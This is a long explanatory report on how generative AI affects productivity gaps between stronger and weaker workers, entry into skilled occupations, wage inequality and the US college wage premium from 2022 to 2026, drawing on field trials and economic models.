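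In customer support, the gap narrowed in absolute terms too. The weakest fifth of workers solved half a problem more per hour and the strongest fifth gained almost nothing, so the ratio of the strongest group's output to the weakest group's fell by about 26 percent (1/1.36 = 0.74).

Consultants' performance also became more equal, though the stronger ones still improved. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released in 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks related to launching a new product, consultants who initially ranked in the lower half improved by about 43 percent, and those in the upper half by 17 percent. Gains of that size reduce the ratio of the upper half's performance to the lower half's by 18 percent, whatever the starting ratio, since 1.17/1.43 is 0.82.

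### Tasks that require judgement

The same researchers gave other consultants a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Solving it required combining spreadsheet figures with interview comments. Without AI, 84.5 percent of the consultants got the right answer, compared with 60.0 and 70.6 percent in the two groups with GPT-4.

These averages show that the AI misled some consultants, but not whether it misled the weaker ones most. Newer models can also do many things GPT-4 couldn't. But users still have to notice when a model's answer is wrong, which is harder for people who couldn't have done the task themselves.

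In Kenya, access to AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker small businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 owners an adviser built on GPT-4 and tracked all the owners' revenues and profits. They found no significant effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15 percent, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse. The ratio of the first group's performance to the second's therefore rose by about a quarter (1.15/0.92 = 1.25).

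Otis and colleagues found that the difference came from which suggestions owners chose and how they carried them out. The stronger owners hadn't asked better questions or received better advice.

That probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier trials. The writing tasks came with all the necessary information, and ChatGPT's text was usable immediately. A shop owner who asks how to increase sales might be told to cut prices, advertise or stock new goods, but has to know which of these would work locally and what the shop can afford. The AI gave everyone ideas, but their value depended on the owner's judgement, so its effect was closer to multiplying each owner's output than to adding the same amount to everyone's.

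The support software also protected weaker agents in a way the Kenyan adviser probably could not. The software made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data. Most problems it did cover had come up many times before, so past chats showed which answers worked.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on learning a technical subject. The gains depended on people's skill in using AI, not on their grades or prior knowledge. People with little of that skill gained little or did worse. If this holds more widely, AI could reduce the advantage of a degree and create a new gap between good and bad users of AI.

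AI can also make stronger workers perform worse by disrupting the way they work. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested solutions to customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Customer ratings rose most for agents whose ratings had been low. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem within three days.

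Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant took longer to return to each conversation. So the gap in ratings narrowed partly because the best agents got worse. That decline doesn't help weaker agents, and a firm wouldn't want it to continue. Alibaba could turn off the assistant for its best agents, which would widen the gap again.

### Newer models and AI agents

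The effect of education is hard to measure in a trial within one firm, because employers hire people with similar backgrounds for the same job. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by recruiting 1,174 adults in Argentina through survey companies. The less educated group had finished secondary school and had completed less than half of a further degree, or none. The more educated group had completed more than half.

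Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to work out the cause from a short report and propose a solution. Half the participants could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, here among less educated people without AI. The assistant raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, which narrowed the gap to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size. About 13 percent of the people who weren't supposed to have AI seem to have used it anyway, so the gains from AI may have been somewhat larger than these figures.

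This is the most direct evidence from any of the trials that AI can reduce the advantage of education, and the gap between more and less educated people still narrowed with the newer model. But the researchers chose a task that requires no specialist knowledge and that less educated people could manage without help. The task measures the general benefit of schooling in reading, reasoning and writing, so it provides little evidence about the advantage of specialist knowledge, such as a lawyer's knowledge of the law.

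Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked further questions about the same business problem. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, so they had kept some of the benefit. They still scored 0.200 standard deviations lower than more educated people who had also used AI. People who had used the assistant heavily and had also worked hard on the task did best without it.

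Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the support agents also kept some of their gains when technical failures interrupted the assistant's suggestions. During these outages, agents still finished chats faster than they had before they started using the assistant. The improvement was concentrated among those who had followed the suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so these estimates are rough.

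Unlike these assistants, an AI agent can carry out a whole task while a person supervises. The worker then decides what to delegate and checks the results, and people may differ more in how well they do this than in how well they do the task itself. Suppose each report must be written and checked, and the slower step limits how many a worker can deliver. The weaker of two workers can write 4 reports a week and check 6, and the stronger can write 5 and check 15. Without AI, they deliver 4 and 5. If AI writes all the reports, they can deliver 6 and 15, and the ratio of their output rises from 1.25 to 2.5. If AI later does the checking as well, the difference between them disappears.

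The example assumes that each worker sets aside separate hours for writing and for checking. The model of Benzell and Myers, which Cruces and colleagues cite, also allows inequality to rise at some stages and fall at others as AI improves. The effect on inequality depends on what AI can do and on whether people who are good at one task are also good at the others.

Alibaba tested an agent of this kind in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 support workers, 302 of whom supervised software that handled standard queries from start to finish. These queries made up less than a tenth of all chats. Chats became shorter, but customers rated those assigned to the agent much lower. Supervisors could usually rescue a chat when the software could not solve the problem. They were less successful when the customer was already angry,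 partly because they put less effort into those chats.

That trial mainly compared workers with and without the agent, so it doesn't settle whether agents narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Further evidence from software development is mixed. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 percent. Adding agents brought the total increase to 180 percent, and less active developers gained more.

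But less active developers aren't necessarily less skilled. Cruces and colleagues review a study of more than 160,000 developers in which Daniotti and colleagues found that the gains went mainly to experienced people. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary of another study, reports that experienced developers accept an agent's code more often, whereas less experienced ones were more likely to accept suggestions from the older completion tools. Accepting more code doesn't prove that the experienced developers produced more, and Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in which agents made such developers 19 percent less productive.

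The levelling has persisted with newer models when AI helps people with a self-contained task, but it is still unclear whether it persists when agents do most of the work.

### From equal output to equal pay

Even where AI makes workers' output more equal, their pay may not become more equal. Noy and Zhang name two conditions for higher productivity to raise wages. Workers' bargaining power or competition for staff must force firms to share the gain, and the higher pay must not attract so many new workers that the wage gain disappears.

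A firm can keep the gain from support agents' higher output by raising their bonus targets. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20 to 40 percent of an agent's pay. If the share is 30 percent and an agent's output and bonus both rise by 36 percent, total pay goes up by about 11 percent. But managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that firms commonly raise the targets when too many agents meet them. If the target also rises by 36 percent, the agent earns no more than before. The researchers had no data on individual pay, so they couldn't check which happened.

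Alibaba's workers did better financially during the trial of the AI agent because, for standard queries, the company paid them per chat whether they or the software had done the work. It could have lowered the rate without changing the output figures.

In the Argentine experiment, Cruces and colleagues ranked participants only against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI, and divided each group into three equal pay bands. Participants who ranked higher earned more, but the average reward was about the same in every group, even though average scores differed by as much as 1.4 standard deviations. The researchers chose this rule for simplicity and fairness, but a firm that pays bonuses by rank within a team would also break the link between AI's effect on average output and average pay.

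The Kenyan trial comes closest to measuring earnings, because a small-business owner's profit is their income. It is also the trial in which AI made results less equal.

Pay also depends on the price of what workers produce. Suppose the two workers who produce 4 and 10 units are paid the full value of their output, at a price of 10 per unit. They earn 40 and 100. AI adds 5 units to each worker's output, and the extra supply lowers the price to 6, so they now earn 54 and 90. The stronger worker produces 50 percent more but earns 10 percent less. If the AI supplier also charges each worker 20, they keep 34 and 70. Their pay ratio has fallen from 2.5 to 2.06, but both keep less than they earned before AI, and the supplier collects 40 of the 144 that customers spend.

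How far prices fall depends on how much demand grows. Noy and Zhang think cheaper programming could find many new buyers, while demand for advertising may not grow as much. In customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company they studied could handle the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours. The company might cut jobs, or better service might lead more customers to ask for help. Gains in one task don't always reach the customer. In Demirer and colleagues' data, a 180 percent rise in saved changes led to only 30 percent more software releases, because people still had to review the code and prepare it for release.

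The best support agents may also have a claim to compensation, because the software was trained on their chats to help their colleagues. Part of their knowledge is now in a product that someone else owns, and unless their contracts entitle them to payment for it, the company and the software maker keep that value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may need to reward people for contributing training data, particularly since top agents have less reason to come up with new answers once the software offers an adequate one.

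Hiring determines whether these results affect the college wage premium. Most trials compare people within one occupation, while the premium is the pay gap between graduates and other workers across all occupations. If one graduate earns 8 and another earns 12, and AI makes them equally productive so that both earn 10, inequality among graduates falls, but their average pay stays the same, and so does the premium. Noy and Zhang's participants were all college-educated, so their result concerns inequality among graduates.

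The support study has a different limitation, which is that about 89 percent of its agents worked outside the United States. The assistant improved the English of agents in the Philippines more than that of American agents, so its first effect on American pay could be stronger competition from abroad for support jobs.

Only the Argentine experiment compares education groups directly, and its participants didn't have to get hired first. An employer who still requires a degree won't find out that a less educated applicant with AI can do nearly as well. If employers drop the requirement because AI has simplified the work, more people can compete for jobs that graduates now hold, and graduates' pay could fall even while their productivity rises.

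## Models of easier entry to skilled jobs

AI can lower the pay of skilled workers without taking over their jobs. In a hypothetical town, 100 people know how to prepare company accounts and earn 40 an hour. A new program guides its users through the hardest parts, so another 50 people, who earn 20 an hour elsewhere, can do the work. Firms buy more accounting only if it gets cheaper, so the newcomers have to accept less than 40. If the rate settles at 32, nobody has lost a job, but the original accountants earn 20 percent less and the newcomers earn 60 percent more.

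Economists have recently built models to estimate how large this effect could be. They disagree about whether it is strong enough to narrow wage gaps overall.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Automation can also make a job harder to enter. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found that automation raised wages and reduced employment in occupations where it removed tasks that needed little expertise. Where it removed expert tasks, wages fell and employment grew.

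The main example in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their number fell by 32 percent. Computers had taken over their simpler work, and fewer people could do what was left. Inventory clerks lost the more specialised part of their work to computers, and their wages fell by 13 percent while their number grew by 175 percent.

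Exposure scores don't capture this difference. Suppose a job has three equally important tasks that take 1, 2 and 9 months to learn, an average of 4 months. If software does the one-month task, the average for the remaining tasks rises to 5.5 months. If it does the nine-month task, the average falls to 1.5 months. Software does one of the three tasks in both cases, but the job becomes harder to enter in the first and easier in the second.

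There is some evidence of the same pattern with generative AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job advertisements in 39 countries. In the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, advertised wages rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks. This supports the theory's prediction of rising pay, but its prediction of falling pay is the one that matters for graduates.

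### Matching skills to tasks

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) gives the most detailed forecast of lower barriers to skilled jobs. In its model, AI can change a task in three ways. Augmentation makes everyone faster at the task by the same percentage. Automation shifts it from workers to capital. Simplification lowers the skill it requires, which helps only people who weren't skilled enough before.

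The model gives each worker a level from 1 to 7 in five skills: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. Each task has a required level for each skill. Workers who fall short can still do the task, but less productively, by a factor of

exp(−0.044 × shortfall²)

where the shortfall is the number of levels missing in a skill. Because the formula squares the shortfall, lowering the requirement by one level helps most the people who are furthest behind:

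| Levels below the requirement | Productivity before AI | Productivity after AI lowers the requirement by one level | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 96 | 100 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 84 | 96 | 14% |
| 3 | 67 | 84 | 25% |

The 0.044 figure comes from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which includes aptitude tests and follows Americans' jobs and pay over their careers. Althoff and Reichardt use the records from age 25 onward, up to 2022. If people whose test scores fall short of what an occupation's tasks require earn less than others in that occupation, the difference shows how much the mismatch lowers pay. Workers in the model choose among 93 groups of occupations and learn on the job. Switching occupations costs them the equivalent of 29 percent of a year's wage.

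The task data come from language models, which rated the level of 35 narrower skills that each of 19,530 tasks requires, with and without AI. The ratings for work done without AI agree well with the US government's figures for whole occupations. Two economists who rated tasks in their own profession agreed with the language models about as well as they agreed with each other.

Nobody can check the ratings of future AI in this way, so Althoff and Reichardt use slow, moderate and rapid scenarios from a forecasting study by Karger and colleagues. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical work. The moderate ratings imply that AI saves about 25 percent of the time a task takes and can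 do at least nine tenths of the work in 22 percent of tasks. When a skill requirement changes, it most often falls by one level.

### A forecast of narrower wage gaps

In the model's moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent in the long run. The 90–10 wage ratio (the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th) falls by 24 percent, from 2.96 to about 2.25. The ratio falls by 13 percent in the slow scenario and 33 percent in the rapid one.

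Simplification accounts for the narrowing of wage inequality, which would rise slightly without it. Most of the increase in average wages comes from the other two changes. Augmentation alone would raise average wages by 22 percent and automation alone by 8 percent, while simplification alone would lower them by 3 percent. People in the model learn by doing tasks slightly above their level, so easier tasks teach them less, and average verbal skill falls from 3.58 to 3.34.

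The gap narrows mainly because low wages rise, while wages at the 99th percentile hardly change. But the model is unreliable for top pay because it starts with too little inequality. The best-paid 1 percent earn 5 percent of all wages in the survey, compared with 2 percent in the model.

Verbal skills lose the most value. Each extra level of verbal skill at the start of a career reduces a person's benefit from AI by the equivalent of a permanent 0.8 percent pay cut. Manual and mathematical skills hold their value better. Althoff and Reichardt combine these results with data on the skills each degree subject teaches, and find that law, philosophy, sociology, religion and political science lose value relative to the average subject, while engineering, mechanics, architecture and physics gain. Because these changes are relative, a law degree could lose value against an engineering degree and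 still pay far better than no degree.

Engineering and architecture are also among the occupations whose average pay falls most, partly because simplification lets in less skilled people, who lower the average. An engineering graduate's own pay can therefore hold up better than the average for engineers.

Job advertisements give the forecast some support. Since 2022, advertisements in the occupations that the model predicts AI will simplify most have used less specialist vocabulary relative to those in other occupations. There was no such trend before 2022. By early 2026, each additional standard deviation of predicted simplification was associated with a drop of 0.4 standard deviations in this measure of expertise. However, advertisements may not reflect whom employers hire.

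Althoff and Reichardt also point to radiologists, who use AI more than most doctors. Between 2016 and 2024 their number grew by 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for all workers, but their pay grew more slowly than average. Simplification would produce this pattern, but it's weak evidence, because becoming a radiologist requires years of medical training and a licence. As *AI and jobs* (2025) points out, the expertise a job requires depends partly on licensing rules, which don't change just because the work gets easier.

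### The cost of adopting AI

Surveys by Humlum and Vestergaard and by Bick and colleagues show that less skilled workers have been slower to adopt AI, although they would gain most if it made skilled jobs simpler. The models discussed so far leave out this delay because they assume that everyone uses AI as soon as it is useful.

Althoff and Reichardt add a cost of adopting AI, which covers training, time and reorganisation. They estimate it from how many people with different levels of education used AI at work in 2024. The cost is 28 percent of a worker's output for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly and 22 percent for the quarter who learn fastest.

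A firm therefore adopts AI for a slow learner only if it raises that worker's output by at least 39 percent (1/0.72 = 1.39), compared with 28 percent for a fast learner (1/0.78 = 1.28). If AI raised everyone's output by a third, firms would give it only to the faster learners, and the pay gap would widen. Simplification counteracts this effect because slower learners usually gain more from AI.

With these costs, the 90–10 ratio falls by 15 percent instead of 24, and average wages rise by 0.3 percent instead of 28. A 28 percent rise would let low earners catch up without anyone else losing much, but when the average barely moves, some wages have to fall for the gap to narrow.

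The 0.3 percent estimate is probably too low as a long-run forecast. It is based on the assumption that adoption will always be as difficult as the 2024 data imply, but AI tools should become easier to use and firms should get better at introducing them. Althoff and Reichardt also call the estimate conservative.

### Productivity against scarcity

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, include the same kind of easier entry but predict that wage inequality will rise. In their model AI makes skilled workers more productive, which raises their pay, and lets more people do their jobs, which lowers it. They call this the race between productivity and scarcity. For a small change in one occupation, it looks roughly like this:

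wage change ≈ [(σ − 1) × productivity gain − growth in labour supply from new entrants] / (σ + ε)

σ measures how easily customers replace one occupation's services with another's, and ε measures how strongly workers respond to higher pay in the occupation. If σ is high, more productive workers can sell their extra output without cutting the price much.

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rated how much training each of 19,265 tasks requires. High-expertise tasks, the second-highest of five categories, made up 30 percent of the tasks without AI and 8 percent with it. In the average occupation, AI qualifies an extra 11 percent of the workforce and saves 17 percent of working time.

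The effect on entry varies widely even among occupations with the same exposure. AI could take over about 30 percent of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. The teaching assistants' automated tasks include fairly expert work, such as grading, so roughly an extra 30 percent of the workforce would qualify for the job. Almost nobody new would qualify as an aerospace engineer, because the tasks AI could take over there are mostly documentation and record keeping.

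The engineers are also protected because few people have nearly enough training to compete with them. Other highly expert occupations also face little new competition, and they have the largest productivity gains. Occupations in the upper middle become more productive too, but many more people qualify for them. At the bottom, pay rises a little when workers leave for better jobs.

| Effects of AI included | Variance of log wages | 90–10 ratio |
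| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.201 | 3.17 |
| Easier entry only | 0.187 | 2.90 |
| Higher productivity only | 0.253 | 3.88 |
| Both | 0.230 | 3.46 |

The productivity effect dominates, and the 90–10 ratio rises by 9 percent. These figures compare average pay across occupations, so they leave out any narrowing of pay gaps among people who do the same job. Althoff and Reichardt include pay differences both between and within occupations.

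The two models also use very different values of σ, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Hosseini and Lichtinger set it at 5. By their formula, new entrants would have to increase an occupation's labour supply by 68 percent to cancel the effect of a 17 percent productivity gain. With Althoff and Reichardt's value of 1.57, an increase of just under 10 percent would be enough. The formula is only approximate for changes this large.

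The lower value has better support. It is the midpoint of two published estimates for substitution between occupations, 1.34 and 1.81. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe 5 as a standard value, but the estimates they cite for skilled and unskilled labour mostly lie between 1.4 and 2. A lower σ could reverse their prediction that inequality rises.

In a second version of their model, the time people need to retrain depends on both their old and their new occupation. AI shortens the average retraining time from 1.15 to 0.89 years. With productivity gains left out, this reduces the variance of log wages between occupations by about 9 percent. Half of the reduction occurs within five years and 80 percent within nine, so even if easier entry narrows wage gaps, much of the effect would not yet be visible.

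In this version, the number of lawyers and judges more than doubles in the long run, and their pay falls by about a sixth. That is hard to believe while entrants still need a law degree. The model multiplies retraining time by a factor that reflects how hard an occupation is to enter, including any licence. When AI cuts retraining time by a quarter, it therefore also lowers the licensing barrier by a quarter, even though law school takes as long as before.

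Neither version includes firms replacing workers with software. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested this separately and found that it could greatly increase inequality or reduce it, depending on prices and other quantities that nobody has measured well.

### Gains for high earners

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argues in *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* that trials within one occupation can mislead about overall inequality. If AI raises output by 30 percent for the weakest lawyers, by 10 percent for the best and not at all for cleaners, lawyers become more equal but the gap between lawyers and cleaners grows. GovAI expects near-term gains to go disproportionately to high earners, and later automation to shift income towards capital.

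Faster adoption by educated workers would have a similar effect, as would the complementarity that removed most of the narrowing in the UK simulation. These are good reasons to doubt that wage inequality will fall much soon, but they weaken if AI spreads to nearly everyone and keeps making skilled jobs easier to enter.

Changes within an occupation may matter as much as the gap between occupations. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models jobs as bundles of tasks that each worker must perform, including the ones they are bad at. When AI takes over one task, workers spend more time on the others. Those who were especially good at the automated task lose their advantage, while colleagues who were better at the remaining tasks gain.

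A simplified example has three people and a job that is half paperwork and half dealing with clients. Pay equals average output across the two tasks. The first two people have the job, and the third earns 9 elsewhere.

| Person | Output at paperwork | Output with clients | Pay in this job before AI | Pay in this job after AI takes the paperwork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good at paperwork | 12 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
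| Good with clients | 8 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Poor at paperwork, excellent with clients | 2 | 14 | 8 | 14 |

After AI takes over the paperwork, the first person leaves for another job that pays 9 and the third enters the occupation. Average pay in the occupation rises from 10 to 13, although one of the two people who started there is worse off. Freund and Mann find the same three groups in their estimates for language models. Office workers who specialised in processing information leave and lose pay, those who are good with customers or at coordination stay and gain, and people who enter from other jobs gain most.

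Their model deliberately holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so newcomers never push pay down. If entry lowered the price by a quarter in the example, the second person would earn 9, less than before AI, and the third would earn 10.5. The model therefore probably overstates pay rises for people who stay in occupations that many others can enter. Their results are more useful for showing which graduates might lose than for predicting the college wage premium, since both winners and losers in an office may have degrees.

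Early pay data give some support to the idea that schooling is losing value in jobs exposed to AI. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) finds that after ChatGPT's release, the return to schooling fell in the most exposed occupations, while experience became more valuable early in a career and less valuable later. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) also finds that education raises pay by less where exposure is higher, and links part of the effect to more people competing for the same jobs. Both papers rely on exposure measures, so AI may not be the only cause.

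### Capital income in the models

All these models leave out the people who own capital, so a forecast of narrower wage gaps from any of them is not evidence about wealth. Hosseini and Lichtinger's main model has no capital, so nobody pays for the AI and all of the productivity gain goes to wages. Freund and Mann study what people earn from work.

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, firms pay for capital when they automate a task, but nobody receives the money. Workers live on their wages alone, and the 90–10 ratio includes only wages. Althoff and Reichardt acknowledge this and note that capital owners may benefit disproportionately if the return on capital rises faster than wages.

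The missing income could be large. Before AI, workers in the model receive all of an occupation's revenue. In the moderate scenario, AI can automate 22 percent of tasks at 27 percent lower cost. Under the model's formula, an occupation with that share of its tasks automated would pay about 20 percent of its revenue to capital. In a rough calculation without adoption costs, for every $100 workers earned before AI, they would earn $128 afterwards, and capital would receive about $31. Some of that $31 would cover chips, electricity and software, so the owners' profit would be smaller.

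Althoff and Reichardt suggest that because AI is cheap to start using, it could help small businesses compete with large ones and reduce inequality among business owners. But because it is expensive to produce, they think the AI industry could become concentrated in a few firms. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, expects the second effect to matter more, with the wage gap narrowing while a few AI providers in effect charge the rest of the economy a toll.

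## The US college premium, 2022 to 2026

The US college wage premium has fallen since 2022, and AI probably accounts for only part of the fall. AI would lower the premium if it displaced graduates or made their jobs easier to enter, but the premium had stopped growing long before ChatGPT appeared.

### Two decades of stagnation

In 1980, Americans with a college degree earned about 39 percent more than those with only a high school diploma. By 2000 the gap was 79 percent, according to *What happened to the college wage premium?* (Camner McKay, 2025). It then stayed between roughly 67 and 80 percent. Among men, the gap had grown because college graduates' real pay rose while high school graduates' pay fell. Among women, both groups' pay rose, but college graduates' pay rose faster.

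To find out why the growth stopped, Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, used a model of supply and demand that in its simplest form is

log(w_C/w_H) = log(θ_C/θ_H) − (1/σ) × log(C/H)

The left side is the premium. C and H are the amounts of college and high school labour, and the θ terms measure how productive each kind is with the available technology. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one kind with the other. If the supply of graduates relative to other workers grows by 10 percent and technology stays the same, the premium falls by about 10/σ percent.

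Bengali and colleagues estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and workers without degrees, was about 2.5 from 1961 to 1996, so 10 percent more graduates would lower graduates' relative pay by 4 percent. For 1997 to 2023 they estimate about 6, which reduces the effect to less than 2 percent. Firms had apparently become more willing to hire people without degrees for the same work. Technology's yearly boost to graduates' relative pay also fell to a quarter of its earlier size. If the pre-1997 pattern had continued, the premium would have been about 0.25 higher in 2023.

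The later value of σ is a rough estimate, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to more than 30. But other data also suggest weaker demand. Camner McKay reports that the ratio of online job advertisements requiring a degree to those that didn't fell from 1.2 in 2010 to 0.6 in 2020. In the model, demand began to push the premium down around 2010, and Bengali told Camner McKay that she would not attribute the pattern to AI.

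### The drop after 2022

José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín tracked the college premium to 2026 using the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households. They report in their paper's abstract, reprinted on Marginal Revolution, that the premium fell from 0.626 to 0.575 log points. This means that graduates earned 87 percent more than other workers in 2022 and 78 percent more in 2026. They conclude that relative demand for graduates fell, in the first sustained decline in a series that goes back to 1914.

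The conclusion rests on supply-and-demand accounting, which rearranges the equation above:

change in relative demand = σ × change in the premium + change in relative supply

Suppose σ is 1.6, within the range of most older estimates. If graduates' relative pay falls by 1 percent and demand doesn't shift, firms employ about 1.6 percent more graduates relative to other workers. The premium fell by 0.051, so relative employment of graduates should have grown by 1.6 × 0.051, or about 0.082. If it grew by less, demand must have shifted away from graduates.

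A rough head count suggests that the answer is sensitive to σ. Camner McKay gives the share of the labour force with a bachelor's degree as 31 percent in 2000 and 45 percent in January 2025. The ratio of graduates to everyone else therefore grew by about 0.024 a year in logarithms, or 0.096 over four years. If it kept growing at that pace after 2022, the accounting gives these results:

| Value of σ | Supply growth that would explain the whole fall | Change in relative demand if supply grew by 0.096 |
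| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | 0.082 | +0.014 |
| 2.5 | 0.128 | −0.032 |
| 6.0 | 0.306 | −0.210 |

At this pace of supply growth, demand fell only if σ is above about 1.9. The head count is crude because it ignores working hours and groups people who left college without a degree with those who never went. Supply may also have grown more slowly since 2022. Still, a fall in the premium alone doesn't establish that demand for graduates shrank.

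Even if relative demand for graduates did fall, firms may not want fewer of them. Relative demand also falls when restaurants and warehouses compete harder for workers without degrees.

The size of the fall also depends on how the survey measures pay. Bengali and colleagues calculate weekly pay from yearly earnings and find that the gap widened slightly between the pandemic and 2023, when their data end. They note that research using hourly pay found faster wage growth among less educated workers in those years.

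A change in how the Census Bureau records high earnings is another difficulty. Until March 2023, the bureau recorded all weekly pay above $2,884.61 as that amount. In April it began to phase in a higher figure, the average pay of the top 3 percent of earners. As *Practice Makes Perfect* points out, this raises graduates' recorded pay even if their actual pay hasn't changed. Without adjusting either the old or the new values, the change would raise the measured premium, so it can't explain a fall. But many economists multiply the old capped values by a fixed factor to correct for the cap. If they then use the new values unchanged, the error can go in either direction.

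### The part linked to AI

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín also found that pay grew more slowly in occupations exposed to generative AI. By 2026, full exposure had lowered wages by 0.086 relative to no exposure, compared with 2022. Graduates more often work in exposed occupations, so this slowdown reduced the college premium. They attribute about 28 percent of the premium's fall to it.

Together with the other figures, that estimate implies that graduates' average exposure is about 0.17 higher than other workers' on a scale from 0 to 1. Twenty-eight percent of 0.051 is about 0.014, and dividing that by 0.086 gives about 0.17. Without the slowdown in exposed occupations, the premium would still have fallen to about 0.589, a pay gap of 80 percent instead of 78.

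The 28 percent could be too high, because it includes anything else that slowed pay in exposed occupations after 2022. The three economists call the pattern noncausal. The figure could also be too low, because a calculation based on average exposure leaves out any change in what a degree is worth within an occupation, such as a smaller pay difference between office managers with and without degrees.

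*Practice Makes Perfect* estimates that second effect by comparing the most and least exposed quarters of occupations, using the same survey up to June 2026. In the most exposed group, each extra year of schooling raised log pay by 0.075 before ChatGPT and by 0.069 afterwards. In the least exposed group, the figure stayed at 0.017. With controls, the estimated drop is 0.0055 per year of schooling, or 0.022 for a four-year degree.

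The same estimates imply that log pay for a graduate with 15 years of experience in a highly exposed occupation was about 0.032 lower, on average between ChatGPT's release and June 2026, than if it had followed the path of pay in the least exposed occupations. A loss of that size would account for less than two thirds of the 0.051 fall in the premium, even if every graduate worked in a highly exposed occupation and no other workers lost pay.

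The drop in the value of schooling passes several tests. Moving the shock to January 2020 produces no effect, and leaving out computer and mathematical occupations reduces the estimate only slightly, to 0.0049. The treatment of top earners matters much more. Using the Census Bureau's new figures for the highest earnings shrinks the estimate to 0.0009. The researchers consider that test too harsh because it gives every capped worker in a given month the same wage. Applying the old cap to all years gives 0.0053.

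The timing fits AI less well. The return to schooling fell by 0.0091 in the first twelve months after ChatGPT's release, more than the average for the whole period, even though AI was still spreading through workplaces. If firms' use of AI caused the drop, the drop should have grown as use increased. Comparing two groups of occupations that both have low exposure to AI also shows a drop of similar size, but that drop began before ChatGPT's release.

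Another working paper, by Absawy, uses the same survey and reports a rising education premium. *Practice Makes Perfect* suggests that the change in how top earnings are recorded may partly explain the disagreement.

### Pay in exposed occupations

The three economists study the connection with AI more directly in a second paper. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, cover finance, information, real estate, professional services, company management and administrative support. They use Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings, and estimate how pay changed in more exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones in the same industry:

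log wage = occupation effect + industry-year effect + β × AI exposure + θ × suitability for remote work

The occupation effect, estimated separately for each industry, removes permanent pay differences. The industry-year effect removes anything that affects a whole industry at once, such as a fall in investment when interest rates rise. Suitability for remote work is the share of an occupation's job advertisements that offered it in 2021 and 2022. β and θ can differ in every year. Because the reference year is 2022, β measures how far pay in exposed occupations has fallen behind since then.

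In addition to a government survey, Azar and colleagues use data from the workforce information company Revelio Labs. These come largely from online CVs and professional profiles, and make it possible to compare occupations within the same firm. In both sources, pay in exposed occupations has fallen behind:

| Data | Pay measured | Year | Relative decline from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure |
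| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government survey | Median hourly pay in the occupation | 2025 | 4.9% |
| Revelio, job advertisements | Advertised pay | 2026 | 8.7% |
| Revelio, new positions | Estimated starting pay | 2026 | 10.8% |

For example, β in the government data is −0.083 in 2025. The 90th percentile of exposure is about 0.6 higher than the 10th, and 0.6 × 0.083 is about 0.05. Starting and advertised pay react sooner than the pay of people already in a job, which probably explains much of the difference between the sources. Revelio's starting pay is partly a statistical estimate, whereas employers state advertised pay themselves.

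The effect on starting pay grows every year, but in the government data the decline was larger in 2024 (6.7 percent) than in 2025.

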